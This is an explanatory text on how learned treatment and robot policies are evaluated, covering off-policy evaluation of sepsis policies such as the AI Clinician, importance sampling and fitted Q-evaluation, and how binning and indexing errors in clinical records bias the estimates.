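All of these methods still need hardware trials, and one laboratory can cover only a limited range of rooms, objects and tasks. *RoboArena* (2025) spreads these trials across seven academic institutions that use the same type of robot, DROID. Evaluators compare two policies at a time and record which they prefer, and the system combines these preferences into a ranking. Its first study compared seven policies in more than 600 episodes and ranked them more accurately than conventional testing at a single site. But a preference ranking does not give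 a success rate, so the top policy could still fail often. The project's Hugging Face page includes a public set of evaluation data from February 2026.

*AutoEval* (2025) lets a real robot run tests with little human supervision. Learned models detect whether each trial succeeded and reset the scene for the next one.

A larger project, RoboColosseum, was still being planned in November 2026. *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the project and its partner Hugging Face plan to offer 10,000 hours of testing on more than 100 robots in 140 environments, and to publish every trial, including failures. That averages about 71 hours per environment, enough for about 70 trials of each of 20 policies if a trial and its reset together took three minutes.

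## Sepsis treatment: estimating a policy from patients who were treated differently

Researchers can test a robot's policy on the robot, but they cannot try an untested treatment policy on patients. They have to estimate its value from the records of patients whom doctors treated according to their own judgment. Much of the research on this kind of off-policy evaluation concerns sepsis, which is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by an infection. Doctors give septic patients intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, but the best doses and timing are uncertain.

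In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained a policy called the AI Clinician for these two treatments. They took 17,083 intensive-care admissions from MIMIC-III, a database from a Boston hospital, and divided each stay into four-hour steps. They clustered the patients' measurements into 750 states. Each treatment had five dose levels, including none, giving 25 possible actions. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. The researchers counted how often each action led from one state to another, ignored transitions that occurred fewer than five times, and calculated the policy with the highest expected return in the resulting model.

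They then estimated the policy's value from the records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals, where the outcome was survival to discharge. The median estimate was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid on average, and would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with the doctors' 17%. No doctor had yet followed the AI Clinician's advice when the news report *'AI Clinician' can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients* stated that the system's decisions had matched or beaten the doctors' 98% of the time.

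Converting these values into death rates shows how large the claimed improvement was. With a discount factor of 0.99, survival after about 14 steps is worth roughly 88 points and death −88. The doctors' 56.9 corresponds to a mortality of about 18%, close to the 16.4% the hospitals recorded, and the AI Clinician's 84.5 corresponds to about 2%. The conversion is rough because stays vary in length, but a drop of that size would be extraordinary. According to the same paper, 10 to 15 years of attempts at new sepsis treatments had not reduced mortality.

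### Importance sampling

The estimate came from a form of importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have done. The doctors' way of choosing treatments is the behavior policy, π_b, and the policy under evaluation is the target policy, π_e. Under any policy π, the probability of an episode τ is

p_π(τ) = p(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × P(s₁|s₀,a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × P(s₂|s₁,a₁) × …

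Here p(s₀) is the probability of the patient's starting state, and each P is the probability of a response to treatment. Neither depends on who chose the treatment, so they cancel when the evaluator divides the episode's probability under the target policy by its probability under the behavior policy:

w(τ) = p_e(τ) / p_b(τ) = the product over all steps t of π_e(aₜ|sₜ) / π_b(aₜ|sₜ)

This ratio is the importance weight. The evaluator can calculate it without knowing how patients respond to drugs. Multiplying each return G by its weight gives the right answer on average:

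E_b[w(τ)G(τ)] = Σ p_b(τ) × [p_e(τ) / p_b(τ)] × G(τ) = Σ p_e(τ)G(τ) = J(π_e)

With N recorded patients, the estimate is (1/N) Σ wᵢGᵢ.

Suppose doctors gave a drug to 80 of 100 similar patients, and 60 of those 80 survived. Of the 20 patients who did not get the drug, 10 survived. The target policy would treat half of such patients, so each treated patient has a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each untreated patient a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The estimated survival rate under the target policy is (60 × 0.625 + 10 × 2.5)/100 = 62.5%, halfway between the treated group's 75% and the untreated group's 50%.

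The method requires that, in each state, doctors sometimes took every action the target policy might take. If they never took an action in some state, the records contain no evidence about its effect there. The data's support is the set of state and action pairs that appear often enough to estimate. The recorded state must also include everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome. If doctors withheld the drug from patients who looked healthier than those they treated, and the records do not show how healthy patients looked, the weights cannot correct for that difference.

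### Weighted, per-decision and doubly robust estimates

Ordinary importance sampling is unbiased, but its estimates can exceed the highest possible return. If the highest possible return is 100, and only one of 100 patients has a treatment history that fits the target policy, the estimate depends entirely on that patient. With a weight of 1,000 and a return of 100, the estimate is 1,000 × 100/100 = 1,000, ten times the maximum.

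Weighted importance sampling, the version behind the AI Clinician's results, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

weighted estimate = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The estimate can no longer fall outside the range of the recorded returns, and it usually varies much less, but it is biased in small samples. In the example above it equals 100, the return of the only patient whose treatment fits the target policy. With only one patient in the data, it would always equal that patient's return, so its average would be the value of the doctors' policy instead of the target policy. The bias shrinks towards zero as the number of patients grows.

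Per-decision importance sampling gives each reward its own weight, using only the decisions made up to that point, because a later decision cannot change an earlier reward:

per-decision estimate = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ wᵢ,₀:ₜ rᵢ,ₜ

Here wᵢ,₀:ₜ is the product of patient i's ratios from the first step to step t. Weighting each reward by only the ratios up to its step reduces the variance when rewards arrive throughout the episode, such as a reward for each step at which a diabetic patient's blood sugar is in range. It doesn't help when the only reward is for survival at the end, because that reward is still weighted by the full product.

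Doubly robust estimation adds a model that predicts returns. Q̂(s,a) is the predicted return after action a in state s, and V̂(s) is the average of these predictions over the target policy's choices. The estimate works backwards from the end of each episode:

DRₜ = V̂(sₜ) + [π_e(aₜ|sₜ) / π_b(aₜ|sₜ)] × (rₜ + γDRₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ,aₜ))

The model provides an initial estimate, and we use the recorded outcomes to correct it. In the drug example, suppose the model predicts 70% survival with the drug and 60% without, so its estimate for the target policy is 65%. Actual survival was 5 percentage points higher than predicted among the treated and 10 points lower among the untreated. After weighting, each group counts for half, so the correction is (5 − 10)/2 = −2.5 points and the corrected estimate is again 62.5%.

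The method is called doubly robust because its estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the doctors' action probabilities are right, though it can be wrong if both are wrong. Good predictions reduce the variance because they leave less for the noisy weights to correct. SureSim, which combines simulated and hardware trials of a robot, also adds a measured correction to a prediction. The direct method uses predicted returns alone; fitted Q-evaluation is one version.

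### Thirteen decisions in a row

All the methods that use weights work poorly on long episodes. If a policy recommends only one action in each state, any patient whose doctors ever did something else gets zero weight. If the doctors have a 50% chance of choosing the recommended action at each step, the chance that they choose it at all 13 steps of an average stay is (1/2)¹³, or one in 8,192. Among 3,855 patients with stays of that length, the expected number of complete matches is about 0.5. A patient who does match has a weight of 8,192, so one person's survival can determine the result.

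*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) measured this problem on 19,275 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. The team, which included Komorowski and two other creators of the AI Clinician, split the patients at random 50 times, each time training a policy on 80% of them and evaluating it on the other 3,855. On average, only 25 test patients received treatment that matched the policy throughout.

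These 25 patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for all patients. Shorter stays give doctors fewer chances to disagree with the policy. If each decision has a 50% chance of agreeing with the policy, a patient with three decisions has a one in eight chance of matching on all of them. The estimate therefore depends mostly on patients who left intensive care quickly, and provides little evidence about those who needed days of treatment. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients, whose stays averaged six intervals.

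Gottesman and colleagues called the number of patients with non-zero weight the effective sample size. The more usual measure, Kish's formula, also accounts for unequal weights:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

If 25 patients have equal weights, the count and Kish's formula both give 25. Suppose instead that 24 of them match for three steps and each have a weight of 2³ = 8, while the other matches for ten steps and has a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Kish's formula then gives (24 × 8 + 1,024)² / (24 × 8² + 1,024²), or about 1.4. The count is never lower than Kish's figure, and here the count of 25 overstates how much information the data contain.

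The AI Clinician's evaluators avoided zero weights by "softening" the policy, so that it took the recommended action 99% of the time and split the remaining 1% among the other 24 actions. But if doctors were equally likely to choose the recommended action and one alternative, choosing the alternative once reduced a patient's weight by a factor of about 2,400. Softening therefore gives every patient some weight but hardly changes which patients determine the estimate. Gottesman and colleagues recommend policies that offer doctors several options, which would spread the weights more evenly.

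The weights also depend on the doctors' action probabilities, which the evaluator has to estimate with a model. If doctors choose a dose half the time but the model estimates 5%, every patient who received it gets ten times too much weight at that step. Errors like this can leave a few patients with most of the total weight, so a better model of the doctors' choices can raise the effective sample size.

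A larger effective sample size does not always mean a better estimate. An evaluator who wrongly assumed that doctors already followed the target policy would give every patient a weight of 1. The effective sample size would then equal the full sample size, but the estimate would just be the average outcome under the doctors' treatment. Evaluators therefore need to test their model of the doctors' decisions separately, against the doctors' actual choices.

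### Why giving no treatment looked best

Gottesman and colleagues used several estimators to compare the learned policy with the doctors, with random treatment and with never giving fluids or vasopressors. The weighted per-decision estimator ranked the no-treatment policy highest. For that policy, it gave weight only to patients who had received neither treatment, and these patients were less sick to begin with.

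This can happen even when the records describe severity perfectly. Suppose 900 patients are mildly ill and doctors treat half of them, and 5% die either way. Another 100 are severely ill, doctors treat them all, and 40% die. The overall death rate is 8.5%. The estimate for never treating uses only the 450 untreated mild patients, so it is 5%. The records contain no information about how severely ill patients fare without treatment, and the weighted estimator leaves those patients out.

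Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of 450 here because all the nonzero weights are equal, so it does not reveal the problem. The problem does show up in the average weight, which should be close to 1 but is 0.9, because 450 of the 1,000 patients have a weight of 2 and the rest have a weight of 0. The missing 0.1 comes from the severely ill group. With long episodes and very uneven weights, however, the average weight is too noisy to be a reliable check.

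The original AI Clinician results contained the same pattern. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that a policy of giving no drugs had scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models built in the original study. They argued that the evaluation also overstated the AI Clinician's performance. When very sick patients died despite good care, their deaths lowered the doctors' score but barely affected the score of a policy that recommended different treatment, because the evaluation gave those patients almost no weight.

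In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues agreed that the score for giving no drugs was an artifact of looking only at the healthiest patients. They denied that this explained the AI Clinician's score, since its policy gave more vasopressors than the doctors did. They also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time.

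Their reply shows that the AI Clinician was not simply withholding treatment, but not that the patients who matched the policy were typical. Gottesman and colleagues found that matching patients had short stays, which is a reason to doubt that they were. An action that doctors take 5% of the time is common enough to study on its own, but a sequence of several such actions will hardly ever appear in the records.

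The reply also reported that simulating 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy in the AI Clinician's model gave a death rate of 22.47%, almost exactly the real 22.5%. This is good evidence that the model reproduces ordinary care, but weak evidence about the new policy, which relies on the less common actions. Komorowski and colleagues stressed that the system was a proof of concept and nowhere near ready to use on patients.

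The two groups also disagreed about an attempted replication. Jeter and colleagues trained a similar policy on 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs. It recommended no treatment for one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a single example from a different model, trained on a narrower group of patients. The objection is fair, but Gottesman and colleagues had also seen learned policies often recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat nearly all such patients aggressively and many die anyway, so a learning algorithm can assign a higher value to options that were almost never tried.

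Small choices in preparing the data can also change the policy. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 states and repeated the clustering from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the original on only about 26% of treatment choices. With 200 states, agreement fell to about 14%.

Doubly robust estimation did not settle which policy was best. The weighted version gave a higher estimate for the learned policy than for the doctors, with a fairly narrow range across the 50 splits. But the predictive model behind it was too optimistic. Used alone, that model gave the learned policy a value of about 70, when saving every patient would be worth only about 50 at the average length of stay. The weighted per-decision estimator, which uses no such model, showed no clear advantage for the learned policy.

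### The U-shaped mortality plot

The AI Clinician paper also offered evidence that does not require importance weights. It plotted each patient's risk of death against the difference between the dose the patient received and the dose the policy recommended. Mortality was lowest where the difference was zero and rose on both sides, forming a U. This seems to show that patients do best when doctors give the dose the policy recommends.

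Gottesman and colleagues drew the same plot for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Both also produced U-shaped curves, and for vasopressors the curves for all three policies were indistinguishable.

The main cause is that sicker patients receive higher doses and are also more likely to die. If a policy always recommends zero, the difference between the given and recommended doses is just the dose given, so mortality rises with the difference. The researchers' dose groupings make other policies' plots look similar. Each drug has one level for no treatment and four levels that each contain a quarter of the doses given. Most doses are small and a few are enormous, so all but the top level lie close to zero on the scale of the plot. A random policy picks one of the lower four levels 80% of the time, and its plot for those recommendations nearly matches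 the plot for never treating.

The curve therefore mostly reflects how doctors respond to severity. Dose levels of equal width would reduce the problem, but nearly everyone would then fall into the lowest few, leaving little data on the sickest patients. Adding random and no-treatment policies to the plot takes almost no work and would have exposed the flaw.

Many later studies still left out such comparisons. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis records with different algorithms, estimators and rewards. The algorithms' results changed substantially with the estimator and the reward, and in some cases random treatment scored higher than the trained policies. The policies may have been bad, or the evaluation may have been unable to distinguish good policies from bad ones. Neither would justify using the policies. Luo and colleagues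 also found that published studies used different estimators and rewards, which makes their scores hard to compare.

### When to start vasopressin

A more recent study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), simplified the problem to a single decision. Patients in septic shock usually receive the vasopressor norepinephrine first, and doctors may then add another, vasopressin. The researchers trained a policy, OVISS, to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin. They used records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals, developing the policy on 3,608 patients and testing it on the rest.

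The policy would have started vasopressin after a median of four hours of shock instead of five, and at a lower dose of norepinephrine. Lesnick reports in a JournalFeed summary that it would have given vasopressin to 87% of patients, compared with 31% in practice. Weighted importance sampling estimated a higher expected reward for the policy than for a model of the doctors' behavior. In a separate analysis, patients whose treatment matched the policy's recommendations had lower odds of dying in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

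The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review on a critical-care website, notes that when a policy differs this much from what doctors did, few patients' treatment matches it, and some of those patients receive very large weights. The researchers capped the largest weights, which makes the result more stable but introduces bias. The reviewer wanted to know how many weights they had capped. The training method could also choose, without penalty, actions that no doctor had taken in a similar situation.

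The result also depended on the reward. The policy lost 20 points if the patient died and gained 1 point for each hour of survival, plus points for improvements such as a drop in lactate (high lactate is a marker of poor circulation). Ignoring those extra points, the policy earned 24 points for a patient who recovered and left intensive care after 24 hours, and the same for one who died after 44 hours (44 − 20). When the researchers gave every component other than death equal weight, the trained policy no longer beat the doctors.

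Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, add that the small rewards can accumulate over many hours until they outweigh the penalty for death. They suggest repeating the analysis with a reward that prevents this. They also criticize the simple rules the researchers compared with the policy, such as waiting until norepinephrine reached 0.7 µg/kg/min. Current guidelines and evidence favor starting earlier, so a threshold of 0.25 would have been a harder and fairer test.

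Factors missing from the records could also explain the lower death rate. The data did not include antibiotic treatment or whether doctors had controlled the source of the infection. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated an E-value of 1.46, which is how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be associated with both the treatment and death to explain the whole result. For a risk ratio RR above 1, the formula is

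E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

When the outcome is common, the risk ratio is roughly the square root of the odds ratio, so an odds ratio of 0.81 becomes a risk ratio of 0.90. The inverse of 0.90 is 1.11, and 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) is about 1.46. Differences of 46% are not rare in intensive care, where a delay in giving antibiotics might affect both later treatment and survival.

Randomized trials of vasopressin-type drugs suggest a smaller benefit. Murray and colleagues cite a pooled risk ratio for death of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. The trials used different criteria from the policy for patient selection and timing, so the policy's effect could still be larger. Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care physician, said in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes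 these decisions better than clinicians do.

A randomized trial can test part of the claim. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial* describes a trial that compares starting vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of 0.1 versus 0.4 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine. The trial's results will provide evidence on whether starting earlier helps, but not on whether the OVISS policy picks the right moment for each patient.

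### How a benchmark fills in untried treatments

Another way to address the difficulty of off-policy evaluation is to turn the patient records into a simulator. ICU-Sepsis, a 2024 benchmark, does this with MIMIC-III data and a method based on the AI Clinician's. Anyone can then calculate a policy's exact survival rate in the simulator, without importance weights. But the simulator must include the effect of each of 25 treatments in each of 713 states, or 17,825 pairs. Doctors had used the treatment in that state more than 20 times for only 2,238 of these pairs, so the benchmark had to use assumed effects for the other 87%.

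By default, the software gives an unsupported action the average effect of the supported actions in the same state (the mean rule). It also offers a terminate rule, under which any unsupported action kills the patient. In *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026) showed that a policy that picks treatments at random has a survival rate of 0.78 under the mean rule and 0.01 under the terminate rule.

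The first number is high because the mean rule makes picking at random from all 25 actions equivalent to picking at random from the actions doctors commonly used in that state. The second is low because a random policy almost always tries an unsupported action eventually. The doctors' own policy falls from 0.78 to 0.42 because nearly half of its simulated episodes include at least one action that was rare in the patient's state.

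Neither number has to be the truth, but Alif and colleagues proved that the two rules can serve as bounds. Let A be the probability that a patient survives without the policy ever taking an unsupported action, and let p be the probability that it takes at least one. If q is the unknown survival rate of patients after their first unsupported action, then

J(π) = A + p × q

A and p depend only on supported actions, so they stay the same however the benchmark handles unsupported ones. The terminate rule sets q to 0 and gives A, which is a lower bound that requires no assumption about untried treatments, because q cannot be negative. The upper bound is A + p, because q cannot exceed 1. For the doctors' policy, A is 0.416 and p is 0.476, so its survival rate is between 0.416 and 0.892.

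Such a wide interval is seldom useful. The mean rule gives a lower upper bound if unsupported actions have "no hidden benefit". This means that taking an unsupported action once, and then following the policy, is no better than the average of the supported actions. If v(s) is the policy's survival rate from state s under the mean rule, the assumption is that

Σₛ′ P_true(s′|s,a) v(s′) ≤ Σₛ′ P_mean(s′|s,a) v(s′)

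for every unsupported action a that the policy might take in state s.

The argument for the upper bound starts with a patient in state s, where the mean rule predicts survival with probability v(s). If we replace the mean rule with the true effects for one step, the average of v over the next states is, by assumption, no higher than v(s). Using the true effects for another step from each of those states cannot raise the average either. If we continue until every patient has died or gone home, the average becomes the true survival rate, which is therefore no higher than v(s).

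The intervals show which policies the benchmark can rank.

| Policy | Lower bound (terminate rule) | Upper bound with no hidden benefit (mean rule) | Upper bound with no assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy using only supported actions | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| BCQ, restricted to supported actions | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.803 |
| BCQ, unrestricted | 0.705 | 0.802 | 0.838 |
| Doctors | 0.416 | 0.782 | 0.892 |
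| Random | 0.008 | 0.780 | 0.997 |

Given the benchmark's supported data, one policy is certain to beat another if its lower bound exceeds the other's upper bound. The best supported policy has a lower bound of 0.875, so it is certain to beat unrestricted BCQ (an offline learning algorithm), whose upper bound is 0.838 with no assumption. Restricted BCQ, with a lower bound of 0.803, is certain to beat unrestricted BCQ only if we assume there is no hidden benefit, which lowers unrestricted BCQ's upper bound to 0.802. Without that assumption, no policy is certain to beat the doctors or even random treatment.

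Alif and colleagues compared 50 policies on each of 50 simulated datasets. Among pairs in which at least one policy might take an unsupported action, only 6.6% had a certain winner without the assumption, compared with 46.3% with it. The latter share fell to 24.9% if unsupported actions had even a tenth of the largest possible hidden benefit. For unrestricted BCQ, a benefit of that size would raise survival by only 0.4 percentage points.

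Researchers cannot check whether the assumption is true using the released data. A good treatment that few doctors have adopted would violate it, and finding such treatments is one reason to train a policy. Alif and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the whole interval for each policy and the probability that the policy takes an unsupported action, and stating which comparisons rely on the assumption.

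They tested the method on a separate sepsis simulator whose true dynamics they knew. When they used the exact effects of supported actions, all 152,237 certified comparisons were correct, including the 41,907 that relied on the assumption. In another set of artificial problems, they gave unsupported actions a hidden benefit, and 2,342 of the 3,459 comparisons that relied on the assumption were wrong.

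A real benchmark also has to estimate the effects of supported actions from limited records. When the researchers did this in the sepsis simulator, 10.6% of certified comparisons were wrong. Most of the errors involved two policies that never took unsupported actions, so better rules for estimating the effects of unsupported actions would not have prevented them. When the researchers used confidence regions wide enough to cover the estimation errors, they could not certify any comparison.

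Errors could be much more common when the states left out important information. In one version of the simulator, the researchers removed patients' diabetes status from the recorded state, and 43.7% of certified comparisons were wrong, compared with 7.5% when the state was complete. Removing blood glucose as well lowered the error rate to 9.8%, so the rate was hard to predict from how much information was missing.

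## Insulin and stroke treatment: when the records bias the estimate

Importance weights become too uneven to use when treatment involves many decisions. Many researchers therefore use fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which needs no weights. It learns to predict the return from taking a given action in a given state and following the new policy afterward. But FQE learns entirely from the records, and studies of insulin, sepsis and stroke treatment show how researchers can bias the estimate by the way they prepare those records.

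### Fitted Q-evaluation step by step

Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, introduced FQE. The data are single steps of treatment, each with a state s, the action a that the doctor took, the reward r that followed and the next state s′. Q(s,a) is the predicted return from taking action a in state s and following the target policy π from then on. FQE starts with arbitrary predictions, Q₀, and improves them in rounds. In round k, it first calculates a target for each recorded step:

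yᵢ = rᵢ + γQₖ₋₁(s′ᵢ, π(s′ᵢ))

The target is the reward that the patient's record contains plus the previous round's prediction for everything afterwards. That prediction uses the action the target policy would choose in the next state, whatever the doctor did there. (If the policy chooses partly at random, FQE averages over its choices.) FQE then fits a new prediction function to the targets by minimizing the average squared error:

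Qₖ = the function Q that minimizes (1/n) Σᵢ (Q(sᵢ,aᵢ) − yᵢ)²

After the last round, K, the estimated value of the policy is the average prediction over the N recorded starting states:

estimated J(π) = (1/N) Σ Q_K(s₀, π(s₀))

Suppose an insulin policy earns one point whenever the next glucose reading is in range, with a discount factor of 0.9. When glucose was high and doctors gave the dose the policy would choose, the next reading was in range 60% of the time. When glucose was in range and the dose matched, the next reading was in range 90% of the time. If the predictions start at zero, the first round gives 0.6 for high glucose and 0.9 for glucose in range, which is the expected reward from one reading. The second round gives 0.6 + 0.9 × (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 1.302 for high glucose, which covers two readings. Each further round adds another reading, and the predictions settle at about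 8.22 and 8.63. If 70% of patients start with high glucose, the policy's estimated value is 0.7 × 8.22 + 0.3 × 8.63, about 8.34.

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) can join steps from different patients, so a patient whose doctors followed the policy for only one step still contributes to the estimate. With importance weights, one step where the doctors and the policy disagree can remove the patient's whole episode.

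### Why the training values are too high

Many learning algorithms produce Q-values while they search for a good policy. Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, warn that these values are a poor guide to performance because training tends to inflate them, so it can be worth calculating new ones.

The inflation arises because fitted Q-iteration, the learning method on which Le and colleagues based FQE, computes its targets from the highest predicted value of any action in the next state, whereas FQE uses the predicted value of the target policy's action. Suppose five doses are equally good, and the prediction for each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest prediction will be about 12 points too high on average, and this error becomes part of the next round's targets.

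Luck can still affect FQE's estimate, even though FQE never picks the highest prediction. A learned policy favors doses that happened to be followed by good outcomes in its training records. If FQE is run on the same records, the same luck will make those doses look good again, so the evaluation needs records from other patients.

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) found that, in about 450 training runs on stroke records, the algorithms' value estimates from training were 5 to 131 times as large as FQE's. It also cites Tang and Wiens, who found that FQE ranked policies in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.89, compared with less than 0.3 for estimates from training.

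FQE does not always do so well. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared FQE estimates with true returns on 32 benchmark tasks, with 20 policies per task. The average correlation was 0.01, so FQE was almost useless for choosing between policies. Adding a penalty for overestimation raised the correlation to 0.37. All the policies came from one algorithm with different settings, which may have made them harder to tell apart than policies from different methods.

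Like importance sampling, FQE needs enough examples of the actions the policy would take, and a state that includes whatever influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcomes. The type of function it fits must also be able to represent the true values, and the recorded steps must match what will happen when the policy is in use, including the order and timing of events.

### Sorting insulin records into time bins

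Hospital staff measure and treat patients at irregular times, but most learning algorithms are designed for data at regular time steps. Researchers usually divide each stay into equal windows and average the values recorded in each one, which they call binning. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) measured how binning changed the records of 12,238 patients on continuous insulin infusions in MIMIC-IV, an American intensive-care database.

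The researchers looked for moments when staff seemed to respond to a glucose reading. In 39,342 cases, a high reading came before an increase in insulin, with a median delay of 14 minutes. In another 2,049, staff reduced or stopped insulin after a low reading, with a median delay of 8 minutes. The researchers then divided the records into time windows and matched the insulin in each window with the average glucose in the window before.

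Suppose the windows run from 8:00 to noon and from noon to 16:00. A patient's glucose is normal all morning but very high at 13:00, and a nurse raises the insulin at 13:14. In the binned record, the increase follows a normal morning average and falls in the same window as the high reading. A learning algorithm is therefore given an example in which a patient with normal glucose got more insulin and then had high glucose, when in fact the high reading came first and prompted the increase.

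More than 70% of the pairs fell within a single window and were reversed in this way. The share was high even with one-hour windows because the delays were short, and it grew as the windows got wider. If two events are 14 minutes apart and the first comes at a random time, the chance that both fall in the same one-hour window is 46/60, or 77%. With four-hour windows, it is 226/240, or 94%.

Averaging also hides dangerous readings. A low reading of 3 mmol/L and a later one of 9 average to 6, which looks healthy. If staff changed the insulin rate several times within a window, the binned record contains only the average rate, which they may never have set.

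### A simulated trial of insulin policies

The MIMIC-IV records cannot show whether these distortions lead to worse policies, because nobody can go back and treat the patients differently. Frost and colleagues therefore used the UVA/Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies for testing some diabetes technology. Their version had 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. They used 18 for training, six for tuning and six for the final test.

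The simulator moves in ten-minute steps, and the researchers made each decision last for a random time between ten minutes and two hours. To stand in for a competent but imperfect doctor, they trained a policy directly in the simulator and stopped at a version with about 70% to 80% of its best performance. This policy generated 10 million steps of data. The researchers prepared the data in four ways, then trained policies with three offline algorithms: behavior cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, and IQL and CQL, which are designed to improve on them. They trained each combination of data preparation and algorithm 50 times.

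| Version of the data | Performance compared with the simulated doctor | FQE estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Original decision times | IQL and CQL much better | Fairly accurate |
| A separate decision every ten minutes | IQL slightly better, the others no better | Fairly accurate |
| Two-hour bins | None better | Far too high |
| Four-hour bins | All worse | Far too high |

Policies learned from data grouped into four-hour bins performed up to 60% worse than those learned from the original data. On the binned data, FQE predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the policies achieved. An evaluator with only the binned records would have expected a large improvement from policies that at best matched the simulated doctor.

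FQE failed because its targets came from the binned steps. If a certain dose is followed by good glucose levels in the records, a learning algorithm will choose that dose and FQE will predict a good return, even if the apparent effect comes from the binning. Data from other patients do not help if the researchers binned them the same way.

Behavior cloning gives further evidence that the binned records misrepresented the simulated doctor's decisions. A policy that imitated the doctor perfectly would have performed as well as the doctor, but under policies cloned from binned data, nearly every episode ended early because glucose became extremely high or low.

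The ten-minute version kept the order of events but treated a two-hour infusion as twelve separate decisions, so the algorithms learned policies that relied on frequent chances to correct a dose. When a decision then lasted two hours, a dose could continue for much longer than it had in training. These policies also did poorly when they could act every ten minutes. Frost and colleagues suspect that small errors built up over the larger number of decisions and led to situations unlike those in training.

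The researchers recommend keeping the original times and telling the algorithm how long each decision lasted. If a decision lasts Δt steps, the FQE target becomes

y = r + γ^Δt Q(s′, π(s′))

where r is the discounted reward over the whole interval. With a discount factor of 0.99 per ten-minute step, the prediction after a one-hour decision counts for 0.99⁶, or about 0.94.

The experiment never tested the policies trained on four-hour bins at four-hour intervals. Their decisions lasted ten minutes in one test and up to two hours in the other, so some of their poor performance may come from the change in timing rather than from the reversed and averaged events. A hospital could in principle ask staff to follow a four-hour schedule, but they would still need to respond to emergencies in between.

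The simulated decision times were also random, whereas real staff act sooner when a patient gets worse, so the size of the loss could be quite different in a hospital. The experiment still shows that FQE can be accurate on one version of a dataset and badly wrong on another.

### An indexing error in sepsis studies

A related mistake can occur when researchers match measurements to treatments. Many take both from the same time window, so the state can include measurements that the treatment has already changed. For example, a doctor might start a vasopressor at 8:30 because the patient's blood pressure is low, and the pressure might recover by 9:30. The average for the window from 8:00 to noon is then close to normal, and the record seems to show a doctor giving a vasopressor to a patient who hardly needed it.

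In *Off by a beat* (npj Digital Medicine, 2026), Tang, Yao and colleagues identified this error in most reinforcement learning studies of sepsis. Testing the policy on a separate group of patients does not reveal the error, because the same code prepares the training and test data. The policy can appear to make good decisions during the test because it still chooses each treatment using measurements from after the treatment began, which would not exist yet at the bedside.

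The correction is to shift the treatments by one step. If window k runs from time tₖ to tₖ₊₁, then

- state sₖ uses measurements up to the end of window k
- action aₖ is the treatment given in window k + 1

Everything in the state then comes before the treatment. In a table with one row per window, this means pairing each row's measurements with the next row's treatment.

Even with the shift, wide windows can reverse the order of measurements and treatments. Frost and colleagues had already applied the shift to the insulin records in which over 70% of the pairs were reversed. Without it, a measurement taken after a treatment can look like the reason for the treatment, but the shift can make a measurement that prompted a treatment in the same window look like its result. Shorter windows reduce both problems, and using the actual times avoids them.

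Despite this, four-hour windows have been the usual choice in sepsis research since the AI Clinician. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, list 13 earlier studies, ten of which used only four-hour steps. They applied the shift and compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours, using 18,377 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III. A surviving patient earned 100 points, and the doctors averaged 94.09.

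The test data affected the comparison as much as the training data did. When Sun and Tang used one-hour test data, the FQE scores of their main set of policies ranged from 93.38 for eight-hour training steps to 96.87 for two-hour steps. With four-hour test data, the policies from all four step sizes scored 95.30. Sun and Tang think that after they converted the treatments to four-hour doses, the policies behaved alike. Coarse test data can therefore hide differences in how policies would treat patients from hour to hour.

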